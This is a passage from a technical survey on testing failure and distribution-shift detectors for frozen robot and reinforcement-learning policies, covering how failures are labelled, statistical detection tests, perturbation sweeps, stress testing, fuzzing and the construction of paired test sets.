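Danesh and colleagues also argue formally that a policy trained under one set of dynamics is suboptimal under another. They argue that changing a physical parameter from φ to φ′ must change some Q-value, the return expected from taking an action in a given state, by at least a fixed multiple of ‖φ′ − φ‖. They conclude that the trained policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value under the old dynamics, must pick an inferior action in some state under the new ones.

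The proof has gaps at both points. To show that the Q-values must change, it needs a lower bound on how much the change in dynamics alters a one-step update of those values, but the lemma it uses gives only an upper bound. If φ is the weight of a box that no action can move, changing φ leaves the Q-values the same. Even when the Q-values do change, their order may not. If the value of pushing left falls from 10 to 7 and the value of pushing right falls from 6 to 2, pushing left is still best. The argument therefore supports only the claim that changed dynamics *can* make a trained policy suboptimal.

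A policy that has become suboptimal has not necessarily failed. It is suboptimal if some other policy would do better, and it has failed if it falls short of a stated limit. With a limit of −20, a frozen policy that averages −12 is still acceptable even if a retrained one would average −9. A policy can also fail without being suboptimal. If the box is too heavy for the motors, the frozen policy may fail every time and still be as good as any other. Suboptimality would also be a poor label because training rarely finds the best possible policy, so most normal conditions would be marked positive too.

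### From episodes to steps

Researchers also have to decide at which steps an alarm would have been right. The easiest way is to copy the episode's label onto all its steps, but this penalizes a detector for not raising an alarm before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the arm first touches the box at step 15, and the box falls at step 34. The first 14 steps look normal, so if all 50 are labelled positive, a detector's recall cannot exceed 36/50 = 0.72 without false alarms. Its AUROC against normal steps cannot exceed 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.86.

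One alternative is to mark a step as positive if the event follows within the next H steps. If the event happens at step t_c, the positive steps t are those with 0 < t_c − t ≤ H. This rewards short-range prediction. Another is to measure the buffer time,

t_b = t_c − t_d,

where t_d is the step of the detector's first alarm. A positive buffer means the alarm came before the event. This rewards early warning, but a buffer of three steps is useless if the fallback needs ten.

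Haider and colleagues therefore looked for the last step at which the fallback could still have prevented the event. They recreated each episode's starting conditions exactly, let the policy run until one step before the event, then switched to a fallback that stopped all the motors. If the box fell anyway, they reran the episode, switching one step earlier each time until it did not fall. An alarm at or before the last step that worked is a true positive, and a later alarm or none at all is a false negative. For the heavy box, the fallback had to take over about 19 steps before the fall on average.

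Suppose that in the 50-step example the last preventable step is 22. The table compares four possible first alarms.

| First alarm | All steps positive | Event within 10 steps | Buffer t_b | Last preventable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | Correct | False alarm | 29 | In time |
| Step 20 | Correct | False alarm | 14 | In time |
| Step 30 | Correct | Correct | 4 | Too late |
| Step 40 | Correct | False alarm | −6 | Too late |

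The alarm at step 20 is the most useful, since the arm has already touched the box and there is still time to stop. With H = 10, this alarm counts as false, while the alarm at step 30 counts as correct even though it comes too late to prevent anything. With H = 20, both count as correct. Using the last preventable step as the cutoff separates these two alarms, but it also counts the alarm at step 5 as correct, before the arm has touched the box. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every episode would never be late and would have the longest buffers, so both measures need to be reported with the false-alarm rate on successful episodes.

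The last preventable step depends on the fallback as well as the policy. For some events, the fallback would not have worked at any step, so a missed alarm is weak evidence about the detector. Switching to the fallback earlier is also not always safe. A driverless car might avoid a later collision by stopping just after a level crossing, but not by stopping earlier, on the tracks. Finding the last preventable step also requires replaying an episode exactly, which is possible in some simulators but not on real robots.

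Another approach keeps the episode label but scores each episode only once. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It uses the monitor's highest score in each episode, so a monitor isn't penalised for low scores early in an episode that later fails. It compares failures only with successes at the same task, so a monitor gets no credit for merely giving harder tasks higher scores.

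Jadhav and colleagues also found that episode length can reveal whether the robot failed. In their simulated tests, every failure ran to the time limit, while successes ended as soon as the robot finished. On one set of tasks, elapsed time alone flagged every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. They therefore used scores only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded episode, which reduced the AUROC of elapsed time to 0.500. This cutoff also discards any genuine warning that comes later in a long episode.

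### A detector built on a performance bound

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) builds failure into the definition of OOD. The paper defines an environment as everything outside the robot that varies between episodes, such as a mug and its position or a room full of obstacles. Running policy π in an environment produces a cost between 0 and 1. The deployment distribution 𝒟′ is OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher under it than under the training distribution 𝒟 (C_𝒟′(π) > C_𝒟(π)). New objects that a robot arm grasps as reliably as the old ones are therefore not OOD.

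Neither expected cost is known exactly, so Farid and colleagues start by bounding the training one. They use PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a trained model can do on fresh examples than on its training examples. Before training, they choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training on m environments turns it into another distribution, P, from which they draw one policy and keep it fixed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

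C_𝒟(π) ≤ C̄ = C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

C_S(π) is the policy's average cost on the m training environments. D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. The bound loosens as this distance grows, because the policy may have overfit the training environments. Training on more environments tightens the bound. Most PAC-Bayes bounds for policies cover the average over many policies drawn from P, but a robot runs only one, so Farid and colleagues use a version that holds for a single draw.

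In deployment, the robot completes n episodes with an average cost of C_S′(π). The detector computes

ΔC = C_S′(π) − √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)) − C̄

and raises an alarm if ΔC is positive. The square root is an allowance for bad luck, which shrinks as episodes accumulate. If the expected cost has not risen, a false alarm requires either that the training bound was wrong, which has probability at most δ, or that the robot was unluckier than the allowance, which has probability at most δ′. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most δ + δ′.

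With C̄ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the alarm for a grasping policy requires 4 failures in 5 attempts, 6 in 10 or 23 in 100. A second version of the detector gives similar results. It uses a p-value, the probability of costs at least as high as those observed if nothing had got worse, and bounds it by exp(−2nτ²), where τ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds C̄.

A second test uses a lower bound on the training cost to declare that conditions are *not* OOD, and it limits the chance of a wrong declaration in the same way. If neither test is conclusive, the detector outputs "unknown". The guarantees do not limit how often this happens, so they make wrong declarations unlikely but do not ensure that the detector will notice a harmful change.

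Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to lift mugs, with a loss of 0 for a clean lift and 1 otherwise. They then tested it on bowls. The detectors raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three on a real arm. When they placed the mugs over a wider area, the arm failed more often, and the detectors raised an alarm once the area was 0.4 m wide in simulation and 0.5 m on the real arm.

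Farid and colleagues also trained a drone to fly through obstacles, with a cost that rose the closer it passed to them. The clearest test of harmless change used simulated rooms with four randomly placed obstacles, where the drone's expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. When tested on batches of ten such rooms, the softmax baseline flagged 100% of the batches and Max-Logit flagged 98.6%, while Farid and colleagues' detectors flagged 0.1%. In tests with real fans, their detectors raised an alarm when the fans blew at full strength, up to about 5 m/s, although the policy's depth image does not show wind. With narrower gaps between real obstacles, ten flights were not enough for the detectors to reach the required 95% confidence.

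The detector's only input is cost, so a harmless change that leaves the cost the same has no systematic effect on the alarm, however strange the images look. Relying on cost also means that the robot has to do badly several times before the alarm goes off, and that the detector cannot distinguish a policy that copes badly from a task that has become harder. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, so that the robot would not need to fail first. However, the predictions could be wrong under unfamiliar conditions, a problem that measured costs avoid.

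### Statistical tests for harmful shift

The guarantee above applies to a batch of fixed size. An operator would rather check after every episode, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this problem for prediction models in general. They compute an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate, or another bounded loss, from held-out data. During deployment they update a lower bound L_t on the average error rate so far, built to hold at all times at once. The test raises an alarm when

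L_t > U + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the increase the user is willing to tolerate. As long as the true average stays within that tolerance, the probability of *ever* raising an alarm is at most δ. The method requires no special training, so the same test could run on a frozen policy by counting each failed episode as an error.

When images of handwritten digits were altered, only shifting the digit's position consistently triggered the test, though to a person this looks like one of the mildest changes. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog to photographs at three strengths, only the heaviest fog consistently triggered it. These results fit the test's purpose, but the test needs the correct answers, though they can arrive late.

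Greenberg and Mannor's test uses rewards and can raise an alarm before an episode ends. From recorded normal episodes, they estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ of rewards across steps. The test weights new rewards by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if the weighted sum is too low. The weights account for the noise at each step and the correlations between steps. If rewards follow a normal distribution and fall equally at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often. In simulated control tasks, Greenberg and Mannor's test was more powerful than standard tests, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but it can't run where the reward is unavailable after deployment.

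Later methods are designed to need fewer correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a rise in error using only the model's inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that provably resists raising alarms when a shift does no harm. Both methods must infer errors without observing them. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that label-free guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check. They combine a few correct answers with many guesses from another model, and use the correct answers to remove the bias in the guesses.

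In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, noise in a stream of images gradually increased until the classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at time step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only correct answers raised one at about step 800. A method that used no correct answers raised no alarm during the experiment. They tested image classification, question answering and telecommunications, and left robotics to future work.

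Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 episodes, then in 25% after a change, and the operator tolerates an average of up to 10%. Even with perfect knowledge of these rates, the average would not pass 10% until 334 episodes after the change, after about 83 more failures. Starting a fresh test at every step, as Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe, keeps earlier episodes from lowering the average, but the guarantee becomes an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, so false alarms will eventually occur.

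These delays may be acceptable for a recommendation system that makes thousands of minor mistakes, but not for a robot whose first failure could injure someone. A failure in a simulator wastes only computing time, so researchers can run a policy hundreds of times under each perturbation setting and use its measured performance to decide which settings are damaging. They can then test whether a faster detector raises the alarm before the failure occurs.

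## Finding the settings in which a trained policy degrades

Researchers can find damaging conditions most directly with a sweep, running the frozen policy under many perturbation settings and measuring how often it fails in each. A sweep takes many episodes, but it doesn't use a detector, so the results cannot favour one. Automated searches find failures in far fewer episodes, but yield a biased sample of them.

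### The sweep step by step

1. Freeze the policy, then fix the criterion for failure and the highest acceptable failure rate.
2. Choose families of perturbation, such as box weight, camera noise or weak motors. For each family, choose a grid of severities from barely noticeable to extreme.
3. Draw a list of random seeds. Run one normal episode per seed, then one episode per seed under every setting, so that all settings share the same starting positions.
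4. For each setting, calculate the average return and the failure rate, with a confidence interval for both.
5. Mark a setting as damaging if the whole interval for its failure rate lies above the limit, as handled if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise as undecided.
6. Run the handled and damaging settings again on new seeds, and drop any label that does not hold up.

The table applies step 5 with 100 episodes per setting and a limit of 10%. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions.

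| Failures in 100 episodes | 95% interval for the failure rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | Handled |
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | Undecided |
| 11 | 6.3% to 18.6% | Undecided |
| 18 | 11.7% to 26.7% | Damaging |

The last row matches the heavy box, which Haider and colleagues' arm failed to deliver in 18 of 100 episodes. The setting with five failures stays undecided because its true failure rate could be 11%, even though five failures look acceptable. If researchers counted every setting without a proven problem as one the policy handles, they would include some damaging settings among the negatives.

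Shared seeds make comparisons more precise because a difficult starting position affects both episodes of a pair. If returns have variance σ² in both conditions and correlation ρ within pairs, the average difference over n pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.8, pairing gives the same precision as running five times as many unpaired episodes. The correlation falls once the change makes the two episodes diverge. Pairing also helps less when failures are rare. If success falls from 99% to 89% over 100 pairs, pairing reduces the standard error from 3.3 percentage points to 3.0 at best.

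### How many episodes each setting needs

With n episodes in each condition and no pairing, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

If the success rate falls from 99% to 89%, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points with 100 episodes per setting, so the fall is about three standard errors. With 20 episodes per setting, the standard error is 7.3 points and the fall is about 1.4 standard errors. A typical result would then be 20 successes against 18, which can't be distinguished from chance.

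Researchers can also work backwards from the smallest fall they care about. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

episodes per condition. That is 85 for the ten-point fall and about 210 for a fall from 99% to 94%.

Real robots rarely allow so many trials. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran two grasping policies on a robot arm at least 20 times under each of twelve changed conditions, for a total of more than 500 trials. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. Measured over 20 trials, a 65% success rate has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which is still small enough to establish large effects. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%, a fall of about five standard errors. A person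 standing close to the table made little difference, but so few trials could easily miss a real fall of 15 points, so it is more cautious to label that condition undecided.

### Correcting for many settings

If researchers test 40 settings, each at the 5% level, and none affects the policy, an average of two will look damaging by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

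Holm's method limits that probability to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/40, detecting the ten-point fall takes about 180 episodes per condition instead of 85. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/40 and accepts the first k findings, which keeps the expected share of false ones at or below 5% under fairly mild conditions. This is often good enough for a test set, where one wrong label among 20 does little harm. When researchers label settings by intervals, as in step 5, the simplest correction is to widen the intervals, from 95% to 99.875% for 40 settings.

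Picking out the worst settings also makes them look worse than they are. Suppose all 40 settings have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 20 episodes. In nearly half of such sweeps, at least one setting will produce four or more failures, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. Step 6 corrects this by using fresh episodes, since luck in the first run does not carry over to the second.

### The policy has to meet the fault

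Post-hoc injection cannot reveal degradation. The researchers alter the record after the episode ends, so its actions and return are those of a normal run. The loss of average return, D(c), is therefore exactly zero at every severity, even for a fault that would make the policy crash immediately.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues use post-hoc injection for five sensor faults: random noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden offset and a delay. They consider this faithful because each fault can be represented as a change to the recorded observations. But on a real robot, the policy usually reads the same faulty sensor as the detector. If the readings arrive ten steps late, a balancing robot corrects the lean it had ten steps ago. That correction moves the body and changes later readings, so the errors can grow. Post-hoc injection instead pairs delayed readings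 with actions that the policy chose from current ones.

Post-hoc injection matches one real situation, in which the policy's sensors work and only the copy of their data sent to the detector is corrupted, for instance by a bad data link. This fault doesn't affect the policy. An alarm may still help a technician repair the link, but it would interrupt a robot that is working normally.

To measure degradation, researchers have to inject every fault live, at one of three points:

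- A sensor fault alters the state after the simulator produces it and before the policy reads it. The simulator still computes the reward from the true state, and the detector receives the same faulty readings as the policy.
- An actuator fault replaces the action after the policy has chosen it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a stuck actuator repeats an old action while the log shows the one the policy commanded, as an ordinary robot's log would.
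- A dynamics fault changes how the environment responds. Haider and colleagues changed the weight of the box itself. Mittag and colleagues multiply each change of state by up to 2.5 and write the result back into the simulator before the policy's next decision.

The third method is only a stand-in for a physical fault. Multiplying every change of state by 2.5 can produce movements that no single change in weight or friction would cause, so a policy's failure there is weaker evidence of how it would perform on real hardware.

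### Harm does not always grow with severity

A binary search for the severity at which the policy starts to fail saves episodes, but it works only if harm rises steadily with severity. An arm may lift a box that is 20 times too heavy and drop it in some episodes. If the box is 200 times too heavy, the arm cannot lift it at all, so the drops stop while missed deliveries reach 100%. A search that counted only drops could misclassify the heavier box as safe.

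Delays can behave similarly. A walking robot repeats roughly the same movements with every stride, so a delay of one full stride may mislead its policy less than a delay of half a stride. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in recorded data from four of six environments, where the measured effect of an observation delay fell significantly at higher severities.

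Each point on the grid therefore needs its own label, and researchers should not smooth the results with a method such as isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls. If the failure rates at three increasing severities are 5%, 30% and 10%, isotonic regression returns 5%, 20% and 20%, which hides both the peak and the recovery.

### One policy's weaknesses are not another's

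Majumdar and colleagues' two policies had about the same success rate in normal conditions, but one was more vulnerable to blue lighting and to the change in table height, perhaps because their architectures differed. Agents trained for the same task can also differ widely in how often they fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five agents in each of two simulated tasks. In a driving task, the most fragile agent failed about once in 200 episodes and the most robust about once in 2,700. In a task where a humanoid had to stay standing, failure rates ranged from once in 60,000 episodes to once in 180,000.

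A label from a sweep therefore applies to one policy. A claim about a training method needs several policies trained from different random seeds, not just more episodes with one policy. Suppose the failure rate with the heavy box averages 18% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Running a thousand episodes with one policy measures that policy's failure rate to within about 1 point, but the method's average remains uncertain by about 10 points. Running a hundred episodes with each of ten policies reduces that uncertainty to about 3.4 points with the same total number of episodes.

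### Changes that are harmless one at a time

A policy can fail when two changes occur together, even if it handles each one separately. Suppose a gripper has 10 newtons of force to spare. A heavier box uses up 6 of them, and so does a slippery surface. The gripper can hold a box with either change, but it drops one that is both heavier and slippery because that would take 12 newtons.

Testing combinations of settings takes many more episodes than testing each setting alone. Nine families with five severities each make 45 settings, or 4,500 episodes at 100 per setting. Two settings from different families can be combined in 900 ways, which would take another 90,000 episodes. Combining only the strongest severity the policy still handles in each family reduces this to 36 pairs and 3,600 episodes, but can miss combinations that are worse at intermediate severities. Mittag and colleagues list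 compound faults among the conditions their experiments do not cover.

### Choosing severities without seeing detector scores

Severity can determine how good a detector looks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM's AUROC on one dynamics fault rose from 0.61 at the mildest severity to 0.93 at the strongest. Researchers who see such scores first can, even unintentionally, choose severities that suit their own method. In their later study, Mittag and colleagues removed this source of bias by fixing the severities before testing any detector. They considered nine kinds of anomaly in six environments, or 54 pairs, and put each pair through the same procedure:

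1. They ran a pilot policy at a range of severities, using 20 reset seeds.
2. At each severity, they measured how much the anomaly altered the data. For some anomalies, this was the typical gap between the altered states and those of a matching normal episode. For others, it was the gap between commanded and executed actions.
3. They fitted an isotonic regression of this effect against severity. The fit is a staircase, and its flat steps are the distinct levels of effect that the anomaly can produce.
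4. They chose five tiers at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect that the pair could reach.
5. They excluded pairs that did not allow this, and recorded the reason.

Of the 54 pairs, 39 qualified.

| Anomaly | Injection | Environments admitted, of 6 | Reason for exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | Post-hoc | 6 | |
| State-feature dropout | Post-hoc | 6 | |
| Regime switch (sudden offset) | Post-hoc | 6 | |
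| Stuck actuator | Live | 6 | |
| Correlation break (shuffled readings) | Post-hoc | 5 | Fewer than five distinct levels |
| Dynamics scaling | Live | 3 | Numerical instability at high severity |
| Gradual drift | Live | 3 | Numerical instability at high severity |
| Observation delay | Post-hoc | 2 | Effect fell as severity rose |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live | 2 | Too few levels, or trigger action too rare or too common |

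The main comparison uses only the four anomalies that qualified in all six environments. The original plan required at least six per environment. Mittag and colleagues lowered the minimum to four when they saw that six was unachievable, but before evaluating any detector, and they left the individual decisions unchanged.

The procedure prevents one kind of selection bias, but its tiers measure how much an anomaly changes the data, not how much it harms the policy. The policy might still do well at the 100% tier, which is the largest change the anomaly can produce in that environment, or might already fail at 20%. The study reports no returns for normal or altered episodes, so readers cannot tell which tiers were damaging. Three of the four common anomalies are known to cause no loss because they are post-hoc, and these three account for 18 of the 24 pairs in the main comparison.

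The exclusions also removed faults that could have been informative. They removed dynamics scaling and gradual drift, which act on the policy as it runs, from the simulated legged bodies HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The tiers come from a single pilot policy, and Mittag and colleagues caution that they do not correspond to actual effects under the policies they later evaluated.

The same procedure would work with D(c) as the measured effect if all the faults were live. It would still not use detector scores, and the tiers would show how much performance each policy loses. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements for every policy. They could keep anomalies whose harm rises and then falls as severity increases, since each setting would have its own label.

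### Searching for the most likely failure

A grid is impractical when a disturbance can change at every step. If the wind can take five values at each of 50 steps, there are about 10³⁵ possible sequences. Adaptive stress testing searches them by using reinforcement learning to train a second agent, whose actions are disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximises

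∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the episode ending in failure,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. They look for the most likely failure because some failure can nearly always be reached. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the search rewards its agent for both the likelihood of the disturbances and the occurrence of a failure. The system under test can remain a black box.

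Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to the system's developers. They also developed a differential version of the method, which looks for cases where the new system fails but its predecessor does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In those tests, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures, and found them more efficiently, than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a growing tree of possible sequences.

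If p describes ordinary disturbances, the search mostly finds failures under normal conditions, which count as positives only if inputs are labeled by failure. These failures are valuable in a test set because a well-trained policy produces few of them without the search. To find damaging shifts, researchers would have to extend the search to disturbances that p leaves out.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

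Uesato and colleagues also searched for failures within normal conditions, choosing only where each episode starts. After training on 300,000 episodes, their median humanoid agent failed once every 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

When a trained agent rarely fails, it produces too few failures for a network to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoid instead of 110,000, and 5 for the car instead of about 1,000. Finding a humanoid failure took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the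 predictor, instead of 77 hours.

A simpler method, restarting the agent from positions where it had failed in training, took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid case. It found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all those positions but could still fail from others. The predictor has a related weakness, because data from earlier versions of the agent will not help it find kinds of failure that only the final version has.

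### Comparing the fuzzers

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it. For an agent, the input is a starting state or a configuration of the environment. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers and plain random testing on three tasks, giving each method 12 hours per task and repeating every run five times. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. In CARLA, a driving simulator, each input sets the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, so a fuzzer changes many conditions at once.

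The agents were fairly robust, failing on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random configurations. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes each method found. The last column is the number of groups a clustering algorithm found when it sorted the CARLA crashes by the agent's behaviour.

| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Crash types in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
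| Random testing | At random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Favours inputs where small changes strongly affect the reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Seeks failures with varied behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual inputs with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | Favours novel situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
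| SeqDivFuzz | Abandons episodes that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, although its lead in CARLA is uncertain because its count varied greatly between runs. On MountainCar, it barely beat random testing. Random testing also found more crashes than the other four fuzzers on both simpler tasks, mainly because it was fast. It ran about 445,000 BipedalWalker episodes in the time SeqDivFuzz took to run 7,400. When episodes are slow or expensive to run, crashes per episode matter more. QDFuzz had the highest rate on BipedalWalker, with crashes in 5.6% of its episodes, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing.

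MDPFuzz found many crashes in CARLA, but they fell into only two groups, fewer groups than any other method's. A detector could catch nearly all of them by recognising two patterns of behaviour, so a test set built from them would be large but would cover few kinds of failure.

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same configuration. This excludes impossible tasks, just as Lee and colleagues' differential search avoids cases where both systems fail. The filter helps engineers find defects in the policy, but in a detector test it discards crashes the detector should flag, since an operator wants an alarm before any crash, even if the second policy would also have failed.

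### Predicting failures from edited images

RoboART, by Majumdar and colleagues, predicts which changes will harm a robot policy without running the robot under those changes. An image-editing model alters photographs from normal episodes, for instance by adding a person or turning the light blue. A second model checks that the edit matches the instruction. The policy's network converts each edited image into a vector of internal features, and an anomaly detector measures its distance from the vectors of normal images. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of images that the detector flags. The detector's threshold is set so that this formula gives the known success rate on normal images.

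The predictions differed from the results of the real trials by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would harm performance more than a nearby person would. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of new training data under each of the three conditions with the worst predictions for one policy. Retraining raised its success in those conditions two- to sevenfold. It also helped under other lighting and background colours, so the old labels no longer applied to the new policy.

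RoboART's predictions are a useful, low-effort guide to where to collect data, but using them to choose tests for OOD detectors is circular. RoboART predicts failure wherever an anomaly detector flags the images as unusual, so the selected settings would favour detectors of the same kind. They would also leave out settings where the policy fails on images that look normal, which are the failures such a detector misses. Researchers can avoid this by taking the labels from real or simulated episodes and using the predictions only to decide which to run first, as long as they also run some conditions where RoboART predicts the policy will do well. RoboART also cannot find hidden changes, such as a heavier box that looks the same.

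Fixed robustness suites for vision-language-action policies, such as LIBERO-MAX, do not use predictions. Their designers choose the changes in advance instead of adapting them to each policy's weaknesses. This makes policies easier to compare, but a suite can miss a weakness that a search aimed at one policy would find. Majumdar and colleagues point out that building a simulator for a new camera-based task can also take months.

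### Found failures are neither typical nor complete

A search favors starting conditions where failures are likely, so the share of failures in its results is a poor estimate of how often the policy fails in service. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance weighting. If p(x) is the probability density of starting condition x in normal service and q(x) is its density in the search, each episode gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes divided by the total number of episodes.

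Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard and lead to failure 10% of the time, while the rest lead to failure 0.01% of the time. The true failure rate is about 0.11%. If a search runs 1,000 episodes, half of them from hard positions, about 50 will fail, so the apparent rate is 5%. To correct for this, each failure from a hard position gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure from an easy one gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The expected weighted total is 50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98, or about 1.1, and dividing by the 1,000 episodes gives the true rate of 0.11%.

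On the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The estimate is unbiased only if the search has some chance of picking every condition that can lead to failure. If the search rarely samples a dangerous region, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

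Weighting solves the problem for starting positions because their normal distribution is known, which is usually not the case for new conditions. For example, nobody knows how often a warehouse robot will meet a box 20 times heavier than expected. Researchers can instead report a detector's results separately for each setting, and an operator can combine them using estimates of how often each setting occurs at a particular site.

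Finding every failure is harder. Lee and colleagues note that methods that search for failures generally cannot prove that there are none. In the comparison of fuzzers, the starting inputs from which the different methods found crashes hardly overlapped, which suggests that a single search can miss a lot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the number of failures can be estimated the same way. If two independent searches find 200 and 150 failures with 3 in common, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 3 = 10,000. Fuzzers are not independent, because each favours its own kind of input, so this formula would probably exaggerate the total. Even so, such a small overlap means that no single fuzzer's list is close to complete.

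The search can also favour particular detectors. CureFuzz measures novelty by a network's prediction error, which is close to how some OOD detectors compute their scores. It is therefore likely to find unusual failures, which those detectors catch most easily. Random testing and severity grids avoid this problem, and combining several search methods reduces it.

Holding out whole families of perturbation is a partial remedy for incompleteness. Researchers might use noise and box weight to design a detector and choose its settings, then test it on friction and sensor delay. Holding out only some severities makes the test too easy, since a detector tuned on boxes 10 times too heavy will probably also detect one 20 times too heavy. Mittag and colleagues recommend held-out families because designers can otherwise tune their detectors to a public set of anomalies.

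Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with fuzzers instead of families. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes from one fuzzer, then searched for new crashes with the others. An agent can improve on the failures one search finds while getting worse on those another finds. After the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes made the agent more robust against all six methods, by 2% to 80%.

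Warnings transferred much better. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an approaching crash from 25 steps of states and actions. Every classifier was at least 93% accurate on crashes from every other fuzzer, although a classifier that never predicted a crash would have scored about 70%. The task was easy, however, because the crash examples were the last 25 steps before the robot fell, when it may already have been losing its balance. The high accuracy therefore does not show that the classifiers would have warned early enough to prevent the fall.

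## Building the paired test set and computing the scores

Researchers use a sweep to label perturbation settings, but they score detectors on episodes. They therefore run the frozen policy again and sort the new episodes into four groups by whether conditions changed and whether the policy failed. The same alarms can score very well or poorly depending on which groups count as negatives.

### Assembling the four groups

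1. Draw new random seeds. For each seed, run one normal episode and one episode under every setting that the sweep marked as handled or damaging, injecting every fault live.
2. Record the detector's scores, but let every episode finish. If an alarm triggered the fallback, nobody could tell whether the policy would have failed.
3. Label each episode a success or a failure by the same criterion as in the sweep. Store its seed, its setting and, for failures, the last preventable step.
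4. Keep these episodes separate from the ones for fitting the detector and setting its threshold.

This produces the four cases described earlier: normal successes, normal failures, handled shifts (conditions changed and the policy succeeded) and damaging shifts (conditions changed and the policy failed).

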